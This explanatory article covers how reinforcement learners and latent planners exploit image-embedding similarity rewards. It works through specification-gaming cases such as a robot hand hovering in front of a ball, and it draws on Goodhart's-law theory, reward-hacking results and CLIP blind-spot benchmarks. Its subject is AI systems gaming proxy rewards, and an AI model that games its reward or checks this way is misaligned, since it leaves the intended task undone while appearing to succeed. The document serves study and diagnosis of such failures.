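# How planners and reinforcement learners exploit image-embedding similarity to reach states that only look like the goal

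## Using image similarity as a goal

A learning algorithm or planner that controls a robot needs a numerical score to maximize. One way to get this score is to describe the goal in a sentence or show it in a picture, and have a neural network rate how closely the robot's camera view matches it. The algorithm or planner then searches for behaviour that scores well. This method needs few resources and often works, but a characteristic failure is that the search ends at a pose or an arrangement of objects that scores as a close match even though the task isn't done.

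OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes this failure with a person as the judge. A simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but instead it moved its hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to hold it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the post's clip, which shows the hand hovering near a yellow ball.

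*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method used to train the robot. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns to assign rewards to moments of behaviour, so that the difference between two clips' total rewards predicts which clip the person will pick. A learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to collect more of this predicted reward, while the person continues to compare new clips. Nothing in this process measures whether the fingers have closed on the ball, and through one camera, a hand in front of a ball looks much the same as a hand around it. To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the person could judge depth.

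The same loop can run with a trained image network in place of the person, but this removes a safeguard. Christiano's evaluators kept comparing clips as the behaviour changed, so they could vote against a trick once it appeared. When the researchers instead fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. An off-the-shelf image network is in a similar position because its training ended before the robot's began. It has the advantage of a training set vastly larger than the few thousand comparisons behind the Pong reward, but nobody corrects it as the robot learns.

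### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

An encoder is a trained network that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, typically several hundred. This list is the input's embedding, and it can be thought of as the coordinates of a point. Training determines which points lie near each other, and this nearness carries the information. A single coordinate usually has no meaning that anyone could name.

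Much of the work on goals stated in words relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and text into the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. For each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, they computed the similarity of every image to every text, which gives a table of more than a billion entries with the true pairs on its diagonal. The training objective treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these 32,768 texts came with this image?) and each column as the same question in reverse. This trains the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others.

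The researchers first tried predicting the caption word by word, but this was too slow. A 63-million-parameter language model took three times as long to learn the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, as a much simpler baseline that ignored word order. They then trained that baseline on the easier task of predicting which whole caption belongs to which image, which made learning another four times faster.

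Training to match images with captions rewards the encoders for a distinction only so far as it helps them pick the right caption out of the batch. If only one caption in the batch describes anything like a dog on a beach, the encoders can match it to its image without registering which way the dog faces. This matters when the similarity score is later used as a goal, because robot tasks often depend on details this small, such as whether a hand is around a ball or in front of it.

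### Cosine similarity

CLIP measures the closeness of two embeddings by the angle between them. For embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and the goal's embedding were (3, 4), which has length 5. Four camera views might then compare with it as follows.

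| View | Embedding | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | Squared distance to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 2 |
| B | (8, 6) | (24 + 24) / (5 × 10) = 0.96 | 29 |
| C | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0 | 50 |
| D | (1.76, 4.68) | (5.28 + 18.72) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 2 |

Views A and B get the same similarity because their embeddings point in the same direction, and cosine similarity ignores length. Squared distance also depends on length, so it places B far from the goal. Once a program scales every embedding to length 1, as CLIP does, the squared distance between embeddings u and v equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so both measures rank views in the same order.

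Views A and D both score 0.96, yet they lie on opposite sides of the goal, and their similarity to each other is only about 0.84. Different embeddings can therefore have the same score. In two dimensions, only two directions have a similarity of 0.96 to a given goal, while in a space of several hundred dimensions there are infinitely many. A robot can't produce a camera view for each of them, but the views it can produce may have little in common, and some may come from states in which the task is not done.

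### The text reward and the goal-image cost

Two formulas cover most of the practice. With a goal in words, the reward for a state s is the similarity between the camera view of that state and the sentence:

r(s) = cos(image embedding of s, text embedding of the task)

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this formula with sentences as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid to kneel.

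A year earlier, *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) had tried the dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings, the numerator of cosine similarity, as its simplest reward. In plots over short series of images, the score for "inverted pendulum" rose as the pendulum swung upright from either side, as it should. For a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other but dipped at the closest image, so a learner maximizing this reward would have had a reason to stop just before completing the task.

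With a goal in the form of a picture, the usual quantity is a cost, which the program tries to make small:

cost = ‖ẑ − z‖²

Here z is the embedding of the goal image and ẑ is the embedding a model predicts for the end of a planned series of actions. Both sides of the comparison represent images, so this needs only an image encoder, which doesn't have to be CLIP.

### Two kinds of optimizer

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses its own experience to learn a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action. It tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted a little. A similarity score can serve as the reward without any change to the learning algorithm. Rocamonde and colleagues let the agent act, stored the camera images and regularly passed a batch of them through CLIP. The reward for each image was its similarity to a text description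 of the task, which needs embedding only once. A standard algorithm then updated the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Because the rewards add up at each step, the agent keeps collecting reward for as long as it holds a pose that merely resembles the goal.

Planning replaces most of this trial and error with computation. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in their reinforcement learning survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that real interaction takes time and can carry risk, and that a model of the environment lets an agent work out decisions without it. A model that an agent learns from data is called a world model. In latent planning, the world model takes the embedding of the current view and a proposed action, and predicts the embedding of the next view. Chaining these predictions gives ẑ for any series of actions, and the planner looks for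 the series with the lowest cost.

Planners often search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the world model and computes its cost. It keeps the best few, refits the distribution's centre and width to them, and draws again. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around one plan. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new picture and plans again.

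Suppose the goal image shows a block 10 cm to the right of its current position, and the planner chooses only how far to push. The first round tries pushes of 1, 4, 7, 11 and 16 cm. The embedding distance to the goal is smallest for 7 and 11, so the next round centres on 9 cm with a smaller spread, and further rounds close in on 10. This works if the embedding changes steadily as the block moves, because the planner has access only to distances between embeddings, not to the block's position. If the embedding depended mostly on where the arm is, the planner would keep pushes that put the arm in the right place, wherever the block ended up.

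A reinforcement learner receives a similarity score for every view the camera records, while a latent planner scores only the endpoint that its world model predicts. The planner can therefore fail even with a perfect encoder, for example if the world model predicts that a push will move the block but the gripper slides past it.

### Why anyone specifies goals this way

The older alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is hard. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. It combined backward rotation, height and two other terms, but they judged the resulting flip a lot less elegant than the one the robot learned from about 900 human comparisons. A formula can also reward the wrong behavior. In a Lego task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of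 the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Such rewards also need the exact positions of objects, which a simulator can supply but a camera in a kitchen can't.

Human comparisons need no formula, but they take people's time. Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours in their experiments with human judges. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, somewhat more than the $25 of computing for the same run. That is modest for one task, but each new task needs new comparisons, while a similarity reward needs only a new sentence describing the goal.

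Specifying a goal with a picture takes more effort than writing a sentence, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues point out that it also ties the goal to one scene. If a user wants a robot to go to a chair beside a tall flowering plant and shows it a red chair beside a yellow flower, the robot may steer away from a blue chair beside a red flower. The user would have to supply a set of pictures to cover the variation. A sentence, on the other hand, specifies too little, because it leaves out most of what the speaker takes for granted. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this problem to remain even with better encoders, because the more complex a task is, the less of it fits into one prompt.

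Whichever form the goal takes, the similarity score is a proxy for completing the task, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. The size of the gap between score and task depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard the search or training pushes toward higher scores. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would have missed. A robot may therefore do roughly the right thing when an engineer tests a similarity reward with a weak optimizer, then stop doing so after longer training or when the planner draws more samples, even if the encoder and goal stay the same.

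## How an optimizer finds states that score well and miss the goal

Rendering a scene as an image, encoding the image, and comparing its embedding with the goal's each discard information, so many different scenes get nearly the same score.

Rendering discards depth and whatever one object hides from the camera. A still image doesn't record forces either, so a gripper holding a cup can look just like one that only touches it. The encoder then reduces a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to several hundred, and the comparison reduces those to one.

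If the image lacks a detail, a better encoder can't recover it, though a second camera might capture it. In other cases the embedding keeps the detail, but the comparison between embeddings loses it. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found this in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a latent world model. A decoder recovered the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). Yet the squared distance between embeddings, which the planner minimizes, stopped tracking the true distance beyond about 120 units, and moving away from the goal could lower it.

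### States that tie with the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a simple model of optimization that fits this situation. Each state s has a true value G(s), which the designer cares about but can't compute, and a measured value M(s). Selection keeps every state whose measured value reaches a threshold c:

A = {s : M(s) ≥ c}

For a similarity reward, M(s) is the similarity score, and a natural choice for c is the score of a state in which the robot has done the task. The set A then contains every state that scores at least as high as that one. In some of these states the robot has done the task in a different way, and the rest are false positives.

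When the goal is an image, a scene identical to it has an embedding distance of 0, which other scenes can tie but not beat. But a robot rarely reproduces the image exactly. It may complete the task with its arm a few centimetres from where the image shows it, so a realistic success has a distance above 0, and some failures may have a smaller one. When the goal is a sentence, even a perfect scene isn't guaranteed the best score, because the sentence's embedding doesn't come from an image, and a scene in which the task is undone can score highest.

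When members of A tie, the optimizer ends up with the kind that its search finds most easily. For example, *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a cross-entropy planner that draws 300 action sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and repeats this for 30 rounds. Suppose that 60 of the first 300 sequences only bring the hand to its place, that 2 also push a block to its place, and that all 62 score about equally well and better than the rest. The best 30 will contain about one push on average. The planner then refits its distribution to these 30 sequences, so the next round will probably contain even fewer pushes, and pushing can disappear from the search even though it scores as well as moving only the hand.

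A reinforcement learner drifts in a similar way, because random exploration produces some rewarded behaviours far more often than others. For example, grasping a ball takes a longer and more precise sequence of actions than moving a hand near it.

### Three sources of error

A blind spot is a difference that matters for the task but barely changes the score. For example, the encoder may give the view of the hand hovering in front of the ball almost the same embedding as a real grasp. Closing the fingers then barely raises the robot's score, so training does little to encourage it.

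A score can also change a lot with something irrelevant, such as the arm's resting pose, a shadow or a slight shift of the camera. This does as much harm as a score that misses something relevant, because an optimizer only compares alternatives. It will pick an ordinary failure over a success that scores too low, just as it will pick a failure that scores too high.

A high score can also be misleading when the image is unlike the encoder's training data. The encoder produces an embedding for any image, including kinds it wasn't trained on, and the embedding of an unfamiliar image can land near the goal's. Tests on ordinary images won't reveal this. The risk is greatest when the optimizer can alter the image itself, for example by changing an object's texture.

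All of these errors can make a score high in the wrong place, but a score can also fail by giving no useful signal. To test for this, Sakib and colleagues took states from recorded data, picked two neighbours of each, and measured how often the neighbour that was truly closer to the goal also had the smaller embedding distance. A rate of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is chance. In one simulated maze the rate was close to 1 beside the goal but only 0.59 six moves away, where a planner using the score mostly wanders.

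You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, tested LeWM on a simple navigation task. They rendered the view from each position the agent could occupy and computed its embedding distance to the goal. This cost was low near the goal, but it was also low in some areas far from it, where planners got stuck. Even with four times as many candidate plans, the planner did worse than it did with the paper's alternative cost, which measures distance through chains of recorded states.

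### A hand and an object

The following cost is illustrative. The goal image shows a robot's hand in a particular place and an object on its target, and the cost adds up the errors of both:

cost = 6 × (hand error / 5 cm)² + (object error / success tolerance)²

The task counts as done when the object is within one tolerance of its target, wherever the hand is. With a factor of 6, a hand 5 cm out of place is penalized six times as much as an object one tolerance off. That factor is within the range Sakib and colleagues measured for a real planner's encoder. Four plans might compare as follows.

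| Plan | Hand error | Object error | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 1.1 tolerances | 1.21 | Failure |
| B | 2.5 cm | 0 | 1.5 | Success |
| C | 0 cm | 0 | 0 | Success |
| D | 2.5 cm | 1.1 tolerances | 2.71 | Failure |

If the planner's search finds A, B and D, the planner picks A and fails. The cost does respond to the object, as comparing B with D shows, but it gives too much weight to the hand relative to the object. Any hand error above about 2 cm raises the cost more than leaving the object just outside its tolerance does.

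Plan C scores best, so a search that found it would solve the task, but a single plan may be too short to carry it out. The hand has to be behind the object to push it, so if the goal picture shows the hand elsewhere, the robot has to push first and then move its hand. A plan with too few steps for both must give up one of them. If the object starts only 1.1 tolerances from its target, plan A moves the hand and leaves the object alone. If the object starts 4 tolerances away, leaving it alone gives a penalty of 16, and a plan that pushes it to its target scores better as long as the hand ends within about 8 cm of its goal position. With these weights, the planner is most likely to go wrong when the object starts close to its target.

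### Reach, effort and length of search

A false positive does no harm if the robot can't reach it. For example, an arm bolted to a table can't hover in front of a camera that is too far away. The same encoder and goal may therefore work on one robot and fail on another with a longer arm or wheels, because the second robot can reach more of the set A.

Rewards that add up over an episode can also favour a lower-scoring pose that the learner reaches sooner. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. A hovering pose takes 10 steps to reach and then earns 0.5 per step, while completing the task takes 60 steps and then earns 1 per step. If the robot earns nothing on the way, hovering earns 45 in total and completing the task earns 40. Hovering gives the higher total even though the encoder correctly scores the completed task above it.

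The horizon, the number of steps a planner looks ahead, limits which states it can find. A short horizon keeps distant false positives out of its choices but can also exclude the real goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives a navigation example in which an agent that has to leave through a doorway often increases its embedding distance to the goal before reducing it. If the plan ends too early, the necessary first moves look worse than moves that achieve nothing. A longer horizon can reveal the benefit of the detour, but it gives the planner more plans to search and lets the world model's prediction errors accumulate.

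The damage a flawed score does also depends on how long the search runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. In the simplest form of training, the policy moves straight in the direction that raises the flawed score fastest until it hits a side, then slides along that side.

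Optimizing a flawed score can improve a robot's behavior at first and then make it worse. Suppose a robot should keep its hand on a drawer handle without blocking the camera. Its true reward is 3 × (time at the handle) − (time blocking the camera), but the flawed score adds the blocking time instead of subtracting it. The score rises fastest when the robot adds 3 units of time at the handle for every unit of blocking, and each such step raises the score by 10 and the true reward by 8. Once the hand is always at the handle, training can raise the score only by making the robot block the camera more, and each further unit of blocking adds 1 to the score and takes 1 from the true reward.

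Stopping training when the policy reaches the boundary of the feasible region would avoid the loss of true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives an early-stopping rule that does this, but the rule requires the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An engineer who uses an off-the-shelf encoder doesn't have that angle and would need some measurement of true success to estimate it.

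### The kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. In the *regressional* case, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores also picks states whose noise happened to be high. In the hand-and-object example, the hand's position acts as the noise. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is noise. The true value still rises with the score, but more slowly.

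The harm from optimizing an imperfect score depends on how its errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), errors that follow a bell curve produce only a very weak effect. But if the errors have a power-law tail that is thicker than the goal's, so that very large errors are common enough, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring states. For an encoder, this suggests that a few images with wildly wrong scores can do more damage than small errors on all images.

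The *extremal* kind occurs when optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. For a robot, the counterpart is an image unlike the encoder's training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sharp.

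The *causal* kind of failure occurs when acting on the world breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In recordings of successful pushes, the hand and the block arrive together because the hand pushed the block, so the hand's position is good evidence of success. It stops being good evidence when a planner moves the hand there without pushing the block. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same pattern for written answers. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a learned reward may come to favour length, and optimizing it produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the measure without improving learning. Similarly, a hand that hovers in front of a ball can make the camera image look closer to the goal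 without achieving it.

The *adversarial* kind involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where someone pays an agent according to a measure, as in the story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A policy that exploits a similarity reward resembles the breeders because it earns reward in a way nobody intended. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which they didn't expect of the models they studied. The label adds little for a latent planner, because choosing the best-scoring of several thousand candidates is enough to explain its failures.

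### When optimizing a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies an optimizer could never turn against the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

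Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other. If no pair of policies does this, the functions are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner. Even so, a robot with this proxy has no reason to clean the kitchen. An unhackable proxy can therefore still give finished and unfinished work the same top score.

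The main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is simplest for policies that may toss a coin at the start of an episode. Take two reward functions that agree on the best policy and on the worst. Mixing these two policies gives a scale from 0 to 100 percent, where the percentage is the chance of running the best one. Every other policy has a position on this scale under each reward function. Suppose hovering earns the same proxy reward as the 70 percent mix but the same true reward as the 20 percent mix. The 45 percent mix then earns more true reward than hovering and less proxy reward, so the pair is hackable. To rule out every such mix, each policy must have the same position under both functions.

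Skalse and colleagues prove the result by another route for policies that choose each action from the current state alone. It holds even among policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy well doesn't avoid the problem. Embedding similarity can't be expected to rank every behaviour exactly as the true task does, and if it doesn't, it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

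The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A real robot moves continuously, so the theorem applies to a simplified version of it. The definition of hackability also counts every disagreement, however small, including cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour that training would never have found. Skalse and colleagues say this is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

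For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is always a proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies the same way the true reward does. This also applies to a planner that draws 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, because it considers at most 9,000 plans per decision. But embedding distance isn't guaranteed to be such a proxy, and the hand-and-object cost isn't one, because it ranks a failure above a success.

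Reducing a score's average error does not guarantee that an optimizer will reach the goal. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) for the result that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret, meaning that the resulting policy earns much less true reward than the best one would. This can happen because a designer measures error on one set of images, and the optimizer then changes which images occur. For example, a reward model that scores 999 of 1,000 test images perfectly and gives the other, which shows a hovering hand, 1 instead of 0 has an average error of 0.001. A policy that hovers all the time produces only the image with the error, so it earns a perfect score and no true reward.

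### Telling exploitation from failure to learn

A robot that fails its task may have exploited the score, or it may have learned nothing. To tell which, an engineer has to record both the score and true success. If the robot is exploiting the score, the score rises while true success doesn't. In a simulator, the engineer can determine true success from the positions of the objects, and on a real robot a person can judge it from video. With a planner, the engineer can also compare the predicted score.

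| Score of predicted outcome | Score of real outcome | True success | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Improves | The score is guiding the robot |
| Improves | Improves | Doesn't improve | The optimizer is exploiting the score |
| Improves | Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | The world model predicts wrongly |
| Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | The score gives no signal, or the search is too weak |

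*PhyLatent* (2026) has a procedure for separating the second row from the third. For failed episodes in a simulated cube task, it restores the simulator to the moment of the decision, runs candidate plans for real and encodes the views that result. One cost comes from the world model's prediction and the other from what happened:

J_pred = ‖ẑ − z_g‖² and J_obs = ‖z_real − z_g‖²

Here z_g is the goal image's embedding. If J_pred is low and J_obs is high, the world model was wrong. If both are low and the cube is still out of place, the encoder or the comparison is at fault. Sakib and colleagues replaced the world model with an exact copy of the simulator and tested candidate plans in it. Their planner solved none of 72 episodes in which a robot arm had to move an object, so wrong predictions can't have caused those failures.

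The useful control for the last row of the table is to train the same robot for the same length of time on the ground-truth reward, which comes from the simulator's actual state. If that run also fails, the problem is the learner or the training time; otherwise, it is the similarity score.

Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking can depend on the baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a policy optimized for a proxy earning less true reward than a base policy. This definition works when the base policy is already competent, such as one that imitates human driving. But a robot that learns from scratch usually starts with no successes. If true reward counts only successes, the robot can't do worse than its starting policy, even if it ends up hovering in front of the ball with an excellent proxy score.

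Measuring only success can also miss exploitation. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer, rose by 10.9 points. In control runs on the ground-truth reward, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

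## What CLIP and similar encoders fail to tell apart

A camera view with the wrong drawer open can score well only if the score depends little on which drawer the instruction names. CLIP and its successors have similar trouble with exact position, left and right, object counts, small differences in pose, which object has which property, and the word "not". Researchers have measured most of these weaknesses on images and captions, without a robot or optimizer, so it is usually an inference that they also cause false positives in planning or reinforcement learning.

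### Why training on captions leaves blind spots

Photo captions leave out much of what a robot needs. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, and found common spatial words such as "under" or "left of" in only 0.2% of captions. Someone captioning a whole photograph writes "a cluttered kitchen" and doesn't mention where the fork is. The spatial words that do appear can be ambiguous (the viewer's left or the subject's) or easy to guess without the image, as with a house above water. Negation is also rare, appearing in at most 0.7% of captions according to a count cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026).

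Even captions that mention such details may teach the encoder little, since matching rarely depends on them. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, and in another version cut each image into nine patches and shuffled those. Most models lost little accuracy at matching images with captions in either case. An encoder can thus do well on its training objective by recognizing which things are present and ignoring how they relate.

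Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how little the objective pays for "binding", which means registering which object has which property. Take an image, its true caption and one wrong caption, and let m be the true caption's score minus the wrong one's. The training loss for this comparison is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the wrong caption has probability π of being a swapped version of the true one, such as "a blue car and a red dog" for "a red car and a blue dog". An encoder without binding gives both captions the same score, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Perfect binding can lower the loss by at most that much on each such comparison, or about 0.69 × π averaged over all comparisons. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, the average reduction is at most about 0.00007. Lo's full bound adds a similar term for captions that share the same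 words by accident, and a remainder that shrinks as unrelated captions become easier to reject.

An encoder that gets every pairing backwards has only slightly higher loss, by π times the average margin. Lo also proves that a single similarity score can in principle get simple pairings right, so the weakness comes from the training objective and how the encoder combines its inputs. CLIP compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions, so a swapped caption is more likely to turn up than in Lo's single comparison, but ordinary web captions still include very few swapped ones.

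### Pictures that look different and embed alike

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for blind spots by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. From two large photograph collections they kept pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and whose DINOv2 embeddings had one below 0.6. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly. With GPT-4's help they sorted the differences into nine patterns:

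- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to surroundings
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text in the image
- viewpoint and perspective

A sentence can still distinguish two images whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.95. If the embeddings have length 1, they are about 0.32 apart, and their scores against the same sentence can differ by up to that much. Tong and colleagues therefore built a second test, MMVP-VLM, with 15 image pairs per pattern and a short description of each image. A model passes a pair only if it matches both images to their descriptions, which two independent random guesses would do 25% of the time. The table gives some of their results as the percentage of pairs passed.

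| Model | Parameters | Orientation | Count | Position | State | Colour | All nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L) | 428 million | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| SigLIP | 877 million | 26.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 37.8 |
| DFN (ViT-H) | 986 million | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| EVA-02 | 5,045 million | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

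SigLIP, DFN and EVA-02 are later, similar encoders. Larger models and more data helped with colour and state, but Tong and colleagues concluded that the other seven patterns remained hard for every model they tried.

The pairs were chosen to be adversarial to the original CLIP, so its low score is partly a product of the selection, as *un²CLIP* (2025) notes. DINOv2 was used to help choose the pairs, which gives it an advantage. Each category is also so small that one pair changes its score by 6.67 points, according to *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026). That paper reports an average of 39.3 for a SigLIP model of the same design, which amounts to two more correct pairs than the figure in the table.

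Some of this weakness can be repaired. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), training CLIP's image encoder to agree with DINOv2 improved its results on the same test. But a repair aimed at known pairs doesn't show how many other pairs the encoder still confuses.

An encoder that represents orientation or pose poorly could score a mug lying on its side like an upright one, or a humanoid with hanging arms like one with crossed arms. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) lists confusion between action and stillness among 14 faults of CLIP's image embeddings, so a hand resting near a cup might also score like one reaching toward it. These three examples are inferences. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to cross its arms from a text reward, but that failure alone doesn't establish that training found another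 pose with a high score.

### Which object has which property

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. Most pair an image with a correct caption and a second caption that swaps parts of the first. In the attribute test, for instance, the model might have to choose between a crouched cat with an open door and an open cat with a crouched door. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 62% of the time for attributes and 63% for relations, such as which animal is behind which tree.

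They then fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and very similar images added to every batch, which raises π in Lo's terms. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations and kept most of CLIP's performance on ordinary tasks.

Newer encoders still have this problem. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria et al., 2026) tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes. SigLIP 2 is trained on several objectives besides caption matching, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of an image, and Perception Encoder is a recent large-scale relative of CLIP. Each test item has two images and two captions that differ only in a swap of colour, size, material or quantity. A model passes an item only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to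 the right images.

Random scores would pass 16.7% of items, but CLIP passed 1.4%, the largest SigLIP 2 model 4.8% and the largest Perception Encoder 3.8%. A model can fall below chance if the swap barely changes its embeddings, because one caption may then score higher than the other with both images.

SigLIP-style training helps on some tests but not others. It judges whether each image and caption match separately, whereas CLIP's training picks the matching caption from a whole batch. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), models trained this way beat those trained with CLIP's objective, although every model still failed badly. The better models had also trained on a different dataset, WebLI, so the objective may not explain the whole improvement. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 did worse than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. When scene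 complexity increased from level 3 to level 6, SigLIP 2's score for judging the parts jointly fell from 18.9 to 5.9, and OpenCLIP's from 28.8 to 10.1.

ARO varies the caption for a fixed image, but an optimizer maximizing a similarity reward varies the image for a fixed sentence. A poor ARO score therefore doesn't directly measure what the optimizer could exploit. Miranda and colleagues' test includes both kinds of comparison, and the results are still poor.

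The false positive here would be a robot that puts a blue cube on a red one when told to do the reverse. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, whose robots learned to open the wrong drawer and, in a second task, to stack the wrong cube. Luo's group links both tasks to the weaknesses that Yuksekgonul, Kamath and their colleagues measured. But the group's main experiments used reward models built for judging robots, so it is still an inference that robots would exploit colour swaps with plain CLIP.

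### Position and number

What'sUp, a benchmark by Kamath and colleagues, has 820 photographs of pairs of household objects. The photographs come in sets of four that differ only in where one object is relative to the other, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ in the preposition. Two versions of CLIP chose correctly 31.0% and 26.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people. The best of the 18 models tested, which had been fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored 47.8%.

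A further experiment used only image embeddings, which rules out the text encoder as the only cause. The researchers took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted the embedding of a mug under the table, and added the embedding of a bowl under the table. If the model represented "on" and "under" consistently, the result should be closest to the embedding of a bowl on the table. This worked in 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP-type models. The same arithmetic with colours worked in 61%.

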